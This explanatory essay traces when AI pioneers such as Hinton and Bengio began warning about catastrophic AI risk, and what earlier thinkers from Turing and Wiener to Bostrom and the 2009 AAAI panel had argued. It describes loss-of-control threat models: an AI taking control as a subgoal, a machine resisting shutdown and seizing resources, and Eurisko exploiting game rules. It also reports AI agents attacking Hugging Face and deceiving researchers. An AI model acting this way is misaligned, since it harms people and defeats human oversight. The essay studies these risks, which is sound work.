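# When leading AI researchers warned the public, and what they and their colleagues had argued before

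## The people, the dangers and what it means to warn late

In 2023 several of the scientists who built modern artificial intelligence (AI) began to warn the public that the technology could lead to catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the best known of them. Others had published versions of these scientists' arguments since the 1950s. How one judges the delay depends on the reason for it, but outsiders cannot tell from silence alone whether a researcher had never met an argument, had considered it and found it weak, or believed it and kept quiet.

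### The people and the companies

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. ACM (2019), the professional society that gives the award, cited their "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks, the technique behind nearly all of today's AI. Because these pioneers' own work is a foundation of current AI, their views on its dangers carry unusual weight.

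All three had ties to industry when they won. Hinton was a vice-president at Google and an emeritus professor in Toronto. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook, now Meta, and taught at New York University. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, advised Microsoft, as GeekWire reported at the time. They had known one another for decades. LeCun did postdoctoral research under Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s. Their later disagreement over the dangers of AI therefore cannot be explained by one side failing to understand the technology.

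Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, belongs to an older branch of AI. He and Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook, which more than 1,500 colleges and universities use, according to TIME's *Stuart Russell*. He warned about the dangers of AI years before Hinton and Bengio did, and Bengio read his work.

Many of the people who now warn about AI, and many who disagree with them, work or once worked at a few frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models. Google owns DeepMind, a laboratory that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded in London. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman and backed chiefly by Microsoft, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is led by Dario Amodei. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX also build large models.

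### How the systems work

Deep learning replaces hand-written instructions with training. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, loosely inspired by neurons in the brain. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Developers feed the network examples, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. In a network trained on images, early layers come to detect edges, and deeper layers detect faces. A language model is a network trained this way on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote with Bengio as chair, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.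 Increasingly, they also connect it to tools such as a web browser, which turns it into an agent that can pursue a goal over many steps.

Developers don't write a model's abilities into the program. They find out what it can do largely by trying it, new abilities sometimes appear without warning, and its inner workings remain poorly understood. This is one reason even the inventors of the technique could misjudge how fast it would advance.

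### What the warnings are about

People who warn about AI often have different dangers in mind. Present harms come from systems already in use, such as models that discriminate or state falsehoods. Misuse means that people use AI to do harm, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Either misuse or loss of control could in principle become an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

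Hinton distinguishes between the last two dangers. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises an interview in which he named Vladimir Putin as the sort of person who might give an AI a vicious goal, then explained how things could go wrong without such a person. If someone asks an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, a moderately clever system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really clever one would see that the request was meant for people's benefit, but it might still take control away from them, because control is useful for almost any task. The danger comes from subgoals, the intermediate aims a system sets itself in pursuit of the goal it was given. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) notes that Amodei has also warned of both dangers: bioweapons in the hands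 of malign actors, and a superintelligent AI that wipes out humanity.

The evidence differs from one danger to another. Criminals already use AI for scams and blackmail. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. For loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report* relied more on theory and laboratory studies, and in February 2026 it judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents mounted a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and, by Hinton's account, deceived the researchers about what they were doing. The attack was far less serious than a loss of control from which people could not recover, but it made the mechanism Hinton describes much less hypothetical.

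Much of the argument also depends on how capable AI systems will become. Human-level AI can do most intellectual work about as well as people, while superintelligence far exceeds them in nearly all of it. Someone who thinks both are a century away may worry about biased hiring software and autonomous weapons but not about loss of control. Bengio was such a person. He helped start the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and he favoured rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He was early to raise those concerns but, by his own later standard, late to warn about loss of control.

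### Four dates

For each person and each danger, we have to find four dates: when the argument became available, when the person first encountered it, when they accepted it, and when they said so publicly. A gap between any two dates needs its own explanation.

If researchers discover an argument years after it was published, it is mostly because of what their field reads and considers respectable. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio recalled that for most of a career that began in 1986, he gave no thought to the harmful uses of his science because its results seemed so far from human abilities.

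A person can understand an argument without believing it. The disbelief may be well founded, since many alarming arguments are wrong, or it may be motivated reasoning, which means believing what one needs to believe in order to keep doing what one wants. The two are hard to tell apart in oneself. Bengio read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, published in 2019, and understood the case for a danger but did not change course. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, but he also describes himself as "somehow looking the other way". By his account, he accepted the argument in the winter and spring of 2023. He signed a public letter that same spring, so the years to explain are those before he was convinced.

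Reticence means not saying publicly what one privately suspects or believes about a risk. Only the time between accepting an argument and saying so counts as reticence. This silence is self-censorship when nobody has ordered it, but an employer or a contract can also impose it.

LeCun shows why disbelief needs its own category. He has never accepted the argument for loss of control, and he has often said so publicly. American Affairs quoted his quip that "God-like AI" will have to wait for "Dog-like AI". He can't be accused of hiding a fear, and calling him late would assume that the warnings are right, which he disputes. "Late" fits only people who came to think they should have spoken sooner, or who were worried before they said so publicly.

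In Russell's case, the long interval was between raising the question of what would happen if AI succeeded and making it a cause. He took it to the public perhaps two years later. He had raised it in the last chapter of his 1994 textbook, according to *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, a report of a lecture he gave in 2015. That was not yet a warning, and TIME dates his preoccupation with the question to about 2013. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) lists him as an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. By April 2015, in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he was arguing that the field should aim for AI "provably aligned" with human values.

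The GiveWell notes are short but valuable, because someone wrote them down at the time. Publications and public statements leave a record, but usually only a person's own memory shows when they first met an argument and when they came to believe it. People who have changed their minds also have reasons to remember the change in a way that flatters them or shows regret.

### Two kinds of caution

A difficulty remains even when all four dates are known, because two people can believe the same thing about a danger and disagree about what a careful person should say and do. Bengio credits this point to Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance who told 80,000 Hours that he had informally advised Hassabis and Legg before joining Google DeepMind. Bengio illustrated the point with a quarrel between two physicists.

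In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in the United States without a post, learned that a uranium nucleus splits when it absorbs a neutron. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might make a bomb. Szilard wanted physicists outside Germany to keep such results secret, and he asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to propose this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there. In recollections taped some two decades later and published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard said that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it, and that a patient with pneumonia would get excited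 if a doctor gave him those odds of dying.

Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility that the chain reaction would work, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would and taking every precaution.

Fermi's kind of caution suits a forecaster. Someone who must answer yes or no, and puts the chance at ten per cent, should answer no and will be right nine times in ten. Szilard's kind suits someone who has to decide what to do, because that person must also weigh the harm each choice could cause. As an invented example, suppose that if a chain reaction is possible and nobody has prepared, the harm is 1,000 units. Secrecy would prevent half of that harm, but it causes 20 units of harm itself whether or not the danger is real. At a ten per cent chance, secrecy would prevent 50 units of harm on average, more than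 the 20 it causes.

| | No chain reaction (90%) | Chain reaction (10%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Secrecy | 20 | 520 | 70 |

Secrecy is the better choice on average, although it will prove unnecessary in nine cases out of ten. Szilard could therefore be right about secrecy even if Fermi was right about the physics. In general, a precaution is worth taking when the harm it causes is less than the probability of the danger, times the harm the danger would do, times the share of that harm the precaution prevents. Here, secrecy is worth it if the probability of the danger is above four per cent.

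The same calculation can also support Fermi's position. If secrecy does 80 units of damage to science instead of 20, the average loss from choosing it rises to 130, and doing nothing is better. If the damage stays at 20 but leaks mean that secrecy prevents only a tenth of the harm, the average loss is 110, and doing nothing is again better. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), found such objections among physicists at the time. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, and Niels Bohr doubted whether important results could stay hidden from military experts. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar dilemma for governments today, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

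*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2001 passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, illustrated the distinction with a toll bridge. The conservative assumption for revenue is that half as many drivers will come as expected, while for the engineer it is that ten times as many will come, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Taken far enough, this reasoning justifies too much. If the harm in the table were raised from 1,000 to a million, secrecy would be justified at odds of one in 25,000, a threshold that almost any frightening story would meet. The essay does not go that far, and says that extinction by AI would not deserve major attention if it were very unlikely.

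Later events in 1939 complicate the story's use as a parable about AI. Szilard and a colleague found the neutrons in March. Fermi agreed to hold back publication if the majority wished it, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its own results and refused to stop. Joliot had reason to doubt that the plan was serious because, as far as his group knew, only two Central European refugees were behind it. Fermi had also written to Joliot, two days after Szilard's first letter, but had not mentioned secrecy. Weart thinks that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the plan more plausible to the French. Fermi was more famous than Szilard, so his silence counted against the warning even though he was not hiding a fear.

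The French results helped set off official research in Britain and Germany. A year later Fermi, under pressure, did withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. German physicists got that figure wrong and gave up on carbon for their reactors, a mistake that publication could have corrected. Szilard was urging everyone to build faster as a precaution against a German bomb, whereas caution in AI usually means delaying the building or release of systems until people understand their risks better. The story also survives because the chain reaction worked, and people tell fewer stories about remote possibilities that came to nothing.

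"Nuts!" sounded like flat disbelief until Rabi asked for a number, and AI researchers' statements can be similarly unclear. A scientist who calls extinction by AI far-fetched may put the chance at one in a million or at one in ten. In the second case the remark is an honest forecast, but a worried listener would still feel misled. Asking for a number does not always help. A commenter on the Forum essay argued that most researchers have no settled probability of such a catastrophe in mind, even if they will write one down when surveyed. There may be no date when these researchers accepted the risk, and they may have been silent because they had no view, rather than out of disbelief or reticence.

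## 1951 to 2009: the first warnings and the field's reassurance

The main arguments about loss of control were available by 1965, and they came from mathematicians well known to computer scientists. In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers reviewed some of this literature and proposed telling the public that the outcomes it described were unlikely. Ignorance of the arguments therefore can't explain why the panelists were calm, though it may explain why others were.

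### Turing and Wiener

Alan Turing had worked out in the 1930s what a computer can do in principle. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio programme made in Manchester, he asked listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible and to consider what would follow. The machines would not die, he said, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

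In another broadcast that year, Turing considered switching off the power at strategic moments, but thought people would feel humbled as a species even if it worked. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". He did not explain why the machines would take control or what anyone should do about it. Scholars still disagree about how serious he was. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, called these passages "comic-strip stuff". Others read them as satire on intellectuals who feared for their jobs.

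Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in Science, Wiener (1960) argued that people could lose control of machines because machines can learn and are fast. He disagreed with the many people who believed that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put in, and who concluded that they could always step in and change its course.

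His example of learning was a checkers program developed at IBM. It scored each possible move by adding up features of the position, such as pieces gained or lost, each multiplied by a weight. The program then reviewed the record of past games and changed the weights to those that best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using a strategy nobody had written down.

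A machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has done it. Wiener compared the operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they get no signals telling them where their limbs are. Even if a machine has an off switch, its operators need to know in time that they should use it.

Wiener then asked what happens when a machine faithfully pursues a badly stated goal. If a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, it may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production months earlier. A machine that decides when to launch missiles would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differ from what people want for their country, the machine may win on points while the country is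 destroyed. Wiener concluded that when people cannot intervene in time, they had better check that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. Hinton makes the same point with his example of the AI that gets rid of people to reduce carbon dioxide.

Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but a clever slave may end up running the household. This argument is weaker, because a slave has wishes of his own before anyone gives him an order, and Wiener had not shown that a machine would too.

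Wiener asked scientists to imagine where their work might lead and to give up the assumption that the faster they put new powers to use, the better, but he did not ask them to stop. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping with a stronger headline, "Machines That Think Held Evil". Wiener returned to the subject in his book *God & Golem, Inc.* In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he worried about leaving decisions to a machine when we must "ask the right questions in advance" without fully understanding how it will answer them.

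### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied to Wiener in Science in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his argument. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote. He argued that it has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

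This is a fair reply to the comparison with slaves, but it doesn't answer the bottle factory example. The factory has no will, and its owner goes bankrupt because it does exactly what he told it to do. Samuel's subsidiary intentions are what Hinton now calls subgoals. Samuel found them reassuring because they come from the programmer's instructions, but Wiener and Hinton worry that subgoals correctly derived from a careless instruction can produce results nobody wanted.

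Samuel claimed that nothing comes out that has not been put in. This is true in the sense that his program's strategy followed from rules he had written, much as a theorem follows from axioms. But mathematicians can know the axioms for centuries without finding the theorem, and Samuel could not have written down beforehand the strategy his program used to beat him.

He made a stronger point when he wrote that a machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed, which was a real limit in the 1960s. Burck (1964) explained in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, a feature in Fortune, that programmers had to tell a computer in minute detail both what to do and how to do it, and that ordinary programs ran to thousands of instructions. A programmer writing out every step would probably notice if the steps led to a catastrophe. Deep learning has largely removed that protection, which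 depended on how people wrote programs at the time.

Samuel also argued that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. Many AI researchers would accept that the brain is a mechanism without concluding that the will is an illusion, so this choice would not have troubled them.

Samuel (1981) returned to the dispute two decades later, in drafts of a commentary he sent to a mathematician in Pittsburgh. He compared Wiener's 1960 article with a 1952 essay in which Wiener had seen no great harm in computers. Wiener had thought then that the machine was far simpler than the brain, and that its dangers were only those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". So Wiener, too, had changed his mind. Samuel called the essay level-headed and the later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession", and judged Wiener's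 fears "largely unjustified".

In the same drafts, however, Samuel noted that new chips had greatly narrowed the gap between computer and brain that had kept Wiener calm early on, and that Wiener would have been far more worried had he foreseen this. Samuel thus remained unworried even though he had given up the premise behind Wiener's calm. Twenty years without a disaster showed that the computers of the 1960s and 1970s were safe, but gave him little evidence about machines that could do what Wiener had described.

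### Good and Joy

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added an argument about the pace of progress. Good (1962) had already suggested that machines could communicate without "the slow medium of speech" that holds up human committees, and so act as one. His 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good was hardly urging caution, since he opened the paper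 by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine soon.

Good's first step follows from his definition, but the explosion needs a further assumption about how much each machine improves on the last. A commenter on *The Singularity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's 2009 post on the blog Computational Complexity, pointed out that a sequence can rise forever and still have a ceiling. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the last. The total gain is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never reaches 20. If every redesign adds 10 points, there is no ceiling, and if the gains grow or arrive ever faster, there is an explosion. Good had no evidence about which would happen.

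The commenter also observed that a computer able to build another could in principle simulate it, so the new machine can't solve any problem that the old one couldn't have solved with unlimited time and memory. This rules out an explosion in what machines can compute, but not in their speed, which was what worried Wiener.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, went further than any of them in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in Wired in April 2000. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three might one day copy themselves. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, but a small group might be able to misuse the other three technologies with knowledge alone. Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. That would work only if nearly everyone complied, and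 Szilard had faced the same problem when Joliot refused to stop publishing.

Joy was a software engineer from outside AI research, and he drew on forecasts by enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the term "singularity" for the moment when machines overtake people and change becomes extremely rapid. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) contrasted Joy, who found this prospect plausible and unnerving, with Kurzweil, who looked forward to longer lives and greater wealth. AI researchers who wanted to dismiss the whole subject could point out that the fears and the hopes relied on the same speculative forecasts.

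### The 2009 panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the panel in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He told The New York Times that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement" because so many technologists and worried members of the public were talking about intelligent machines. He also compared their ideas to the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Under its terms of reference, which cited Good and Vinge and are still on AAAI's website, the panel was to provide "a review and response to concerns" about loss of human control.

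Horvitz chaired the study with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members, including the two chairs, were prominent researchers, among them Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Russell were not members, nor were any of the living writers whose ideas had prompted the study, such as Vinge and Kurzweil. After months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 of the 25 met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 21 and 22 February 2009.

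In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman summarised the work of three groups in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

| Group and chair | What it discussed | What it proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns and control (David McAllester) | Intelligence explosion, singularity, loss of control | Research on verifying how complex systems behave; a better definition of an intelligence explosion; reassuring the public |
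| Shorter-term challenges (Milind Tambe) | Privacy, cooperation between people and machines, use of AI by criminals and hostile governments | Systems that protect privacy and explain their reasoning; defences prepared before attacks occur |
| Ethical and legal issues (David Waltz) | Liability, decisions about medical treatment and weapons targets, machines that display emotions | More research with ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars |

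AAAI had set up Tambe's group to study the "nature and timing" of potentially disruptive advances. In their interim report, Horvitz and Selman described the group's subject as shorter-term challenges and gave no estimate of when AI might reach human level.

They recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The first group suggested outreach to the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", and wanted to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". But members also agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some still wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was and what risks its different forms would carry.

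The panel took misuse much more seriously than loss of control, for which it proposed some research and a reassuring message. Horvitz and Selman warned of malicious software that could learn about people and secretly act against them. They knew of no such attacks but still recommended work on defences, as Szilard would have done. According to The New York Times, participants also asked what a criminal could do with a synthetic voice that passed for human, and criminals now use AI in much this way.

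### Whether the panel gave its reasons

The first group wanted to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", but Horvitz and Selman never explained it. They reported no vote, probability or time horizon, so a reader can't tell how low the "low likelihood" was, or whether it applied to the next twenty years or to all time. The closest they came to giving a reason was to remark that AI scientists found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

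That was an accurate description of the field in 2009 and a reason to think the danger was distant, but it did not show that people could control highly capable machines once they existed. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who was not on the panel, addressed that question when he explained why he was not worried. He thought building a reasonably intelligent system would be so hard that making it friendly would be easy by comparison. Neither his remark nor the interim report answered Wiener's argument that machines become harder to correct as they become more capable.

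AAAI's page on the panel lists the interim report and a set of briefing slides, but no final report that might have given the rationale. A reader who wanted to know the rationale wrote to McAllester, who had chaired the group. He replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought nobody should rule out "an AI chain reaction in the next few decades", by which he meant a computer that repeatedly improves itself. He added that he was trying his hardest to make this happen.

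McAllester had been open about this view. In July 2009, before the interim report came out, he told Fortnow that machines would definitely overtake people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades, and Computational Complexity published the forecast under his name. He expected the first noticeable sign to be easy conversation with computers, beginning with automated help systems that were actually helpful. McAllester, who chaired the group on loss of control, took the intelligence explosion seriously, but he spoke of it as a goal and gave no public warning about it.

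The phrase "overall skepticism" covered a wider range of views than an outsider could have guessed. Horvitz also said he had mixed feelings. In a radio interview, he said that expecting one of his virtual receptionists to lead to something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. But when asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no. Mitchell told The New York Times that he had arrived at Asilomar thinking Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off. The meeting made him want to speak out more, especially about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting. Selman later described how opinion in the field had shifted.

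Critics at the time came from both sides. Fortnow thought the newspaper's account read "like a bad science fiction story" and believed that people think in ways computers never can. One of his readers compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who believed that nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. On a forum for people worried about AI, a user later paraphrased the panel's message as saying that some people think powerful AI might be a risk, but it isn't. The paraphrase was unfair to the panel, which had made recommendations for research, but it was close to what the panel wanted the public to hear.

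### The comparison with 1975

The panel met at Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University had asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments, such as those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Nobody had shown that these experiments were dangerous. At Asilomar the biologists agreed to resume most of the work under rules requiring stronger containment for riskier experiments, but to keep holding back the most hazardous ones. Regulators relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

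Horvitz and Selman said that they shared the biologists' sense of social responsibility and hoped to write an equally clear report, but that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced sudden advances and a moratorium, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". This defence is reasonable, because Berg's colleagues could name the experiments they wanted to pause, whereas in 2009 nobody could point to an AI experiment that might plausibly get out of hand. Horvitz told The New York Times that some research might belong in a high-security laboratory, but the interim report does not propose this.

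The biologists were worried about their own experiments and told the public so, while the AI researchers were mostly responding to the fears of outsiders. Some panelists said that the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and cited Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film. Berg advised scientists to engage the public early, before the two sides became entrenched as they had over genetically modified food. His advice applies whether scientists want to disclose a danger or prevent a panic.

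Horvitz (2014) outlined a long-term programme at Stanford that grew out of the panel. In the outline, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, he listed loss of control as an open question and asked what research might make it less likely. He also asked whether anxiety about it, which some considered premature, might slow or stop research that would benefit humanity. Hospitals and carmakers were already slow to adopt useful AI, he wrote, and people were dying as a result. He expected the harm from such delays to keep outweighing the concerns some people had voiced about AI.

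## 2014 to 2019: the debate reaches leading researchers

In 2014, the year of Horvitz's outline, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the concerns Horvitz had listed to a much larger audience with his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than people could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Within five years Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had all responded to this argument in public. LeCun rejected it, and Bengio thought it serious enough to deserve research. Hinton doubted that people could control such machines, but he did not expect them for at least half a century.

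### Bostrom's book

Most of the ideas had appeared before. Bostrom combined Good's intelligence explosion with Wiener's fear of machines that faithfully pursue a badly stated goal. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a long New Yorker profile of Bostrom, gives the central example. A machine whose only aim is to win a game would do better with more resources and better technology, and it could not win if somebody switched it off. A capable enough machine might therefore gather resources and protect itself, with no more regard for people than people have for ants. Bostrom called such aims "instrumental goals", and they are the subgoals that Hinton now warns about.

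Bostrom also gave a real example on a much smaller scale, a program called Eurisko. In 1981 it taught itself a naval war game over ten thousand matches, then easily beat its human opponents in a national tournament with a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them meant to be sacrificed. The opponents insisted on a rule change, but Eurisko won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships.

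Bostrom also argued that machines might advance very quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of a genius, because the two have almost identical brains. Researchers could see slow progress for decades, as machines reached the level of a mouse and then a chimpanzee, and then have less warning than people might expect and little time to react. He feared that learning to control a genius-level machine would take longer than learning to build one. The similarity of human brains is weak evidence that the last step would be short, since a small difference in design can still be hard to find.

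Some of Bostrom's reasoning would justify almost any precaution. He calculated that if there is even a one per cent chance that trillions of digital minds will one day flourish, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth more than a billion lives today. Szilard's kind of caution leads to this problem when the possible harm is large enough. But the case for taking AI seriously did not depend on this calculation, because Bostrom thought superintelligence might well arrive within the lifetime of people already alive.

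The book became a bestseller. Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings. AI researchers were much less receptive. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the subject had traditionally belonged to cranks, and that academics avoided it because they did not want to be taken for crackpots.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to bring AI researchers together with the people worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) records the programme of the meeting that he and others organised in San Juan from 2 to 5 January. They admitted no journalists, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. Horvitz and Selman, who had led the 2009 panel, helped to organise it, as did Russell and the founders of DeepMind. This time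 outsiders were invited too, and Vinge and Yudkowsky joined a panel on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, after talks by Bostrom, Selman and Musk. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but that people were ready to listen by the time Bostrom's session began.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his talk, Selman said that "a good fraction" of AI researchers took the subject more seriously than they had at the time of the 2009 panel, five years earlier, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason was that machines were beginning to see and hear. For decades researchers had built programs that could plan and reason, assuming that something else would supply a description of the programs' surroundings. Deep learning could now supply it, and Selman expected combining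 deep learning with older techniques to be a "game changer".

Selman also pointed out that the field had not seen this coming. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but many researchers had given up on them. The ideas had mostly needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. In 2009, the field's slow progress had been the closest thing to a stated reason for calm. Selman's slides removed that reason and gave grounds to distrust the next forecast too. He still listed large gaps in what AI could do. For example, a computer told that a ball had crashed through a table because it was made of Styrofoam could not reliably work out whether "it" meant the ball or the table.

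Researchers did not agree on what to do. Selman thought they might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because self-driving cars need it too. The biologists of 1975 had been able to contain their experiments physically. Selman preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as proven limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a system while it runs.

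The participants agreed on an open letter, which Galef announced on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and thousands more signed later. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were among the early signers, though none appears in the conference's programme or group photograph. The letter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reproduces, calls for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It mentions "potential pitfalls" but not superintelligence or extinction, and it does not call for anyone to slow down.

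The letter's wording was mild enough that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, signed it and also dismissed fears of machine intelligence as a "Frankenstein complex". A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone accepted the argument that humans could lose control of AI. In practice, the letter brought money and respectability to research on keeping AI beneficial. Musk gave $10 million for this research, and academics applied for the money.

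### Eons, evidence and Mars

Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was ridiculous to discuss such things so early because AI was "eons away". Etzioni was more careful. Decades before, he had explored the problem in a brief paper and concluded that it was too remote to think about productively. He thought most of the disagreement was about time. He said that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like real AI within ten years, but that most computer scientists would accept that it would come in a million. He would not rule out being wrong, but as a scientist he wanted to see evidence.

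Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the same reply for years. In an interview quoted in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. A year later, Fortune (2016) reported that he had no objection to a committee on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it", although he had been on one in 2009. He later told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash a much more serious problem, job losses.

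Ng had a point about productive work, since few experiments on the problem were possible in 2015. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require machines to be evil or sentient, as Ng's criticism implied. Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars also assumes that the danger would build up slowly. Settlers could count the population of Mars and see a crisis coming decades ahead, whereas Bostrom argued that there might be much less warning with AI.

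Researchers were misjudging even near-term progress. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that describing the content of an image would be one of the hardest intellectual tasks for a machine and would need at least another twenty years of basic research. A month later Google announced a network that could write captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio answered that the network was only associating images with words and did not understand what it saw. He admitted that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong.

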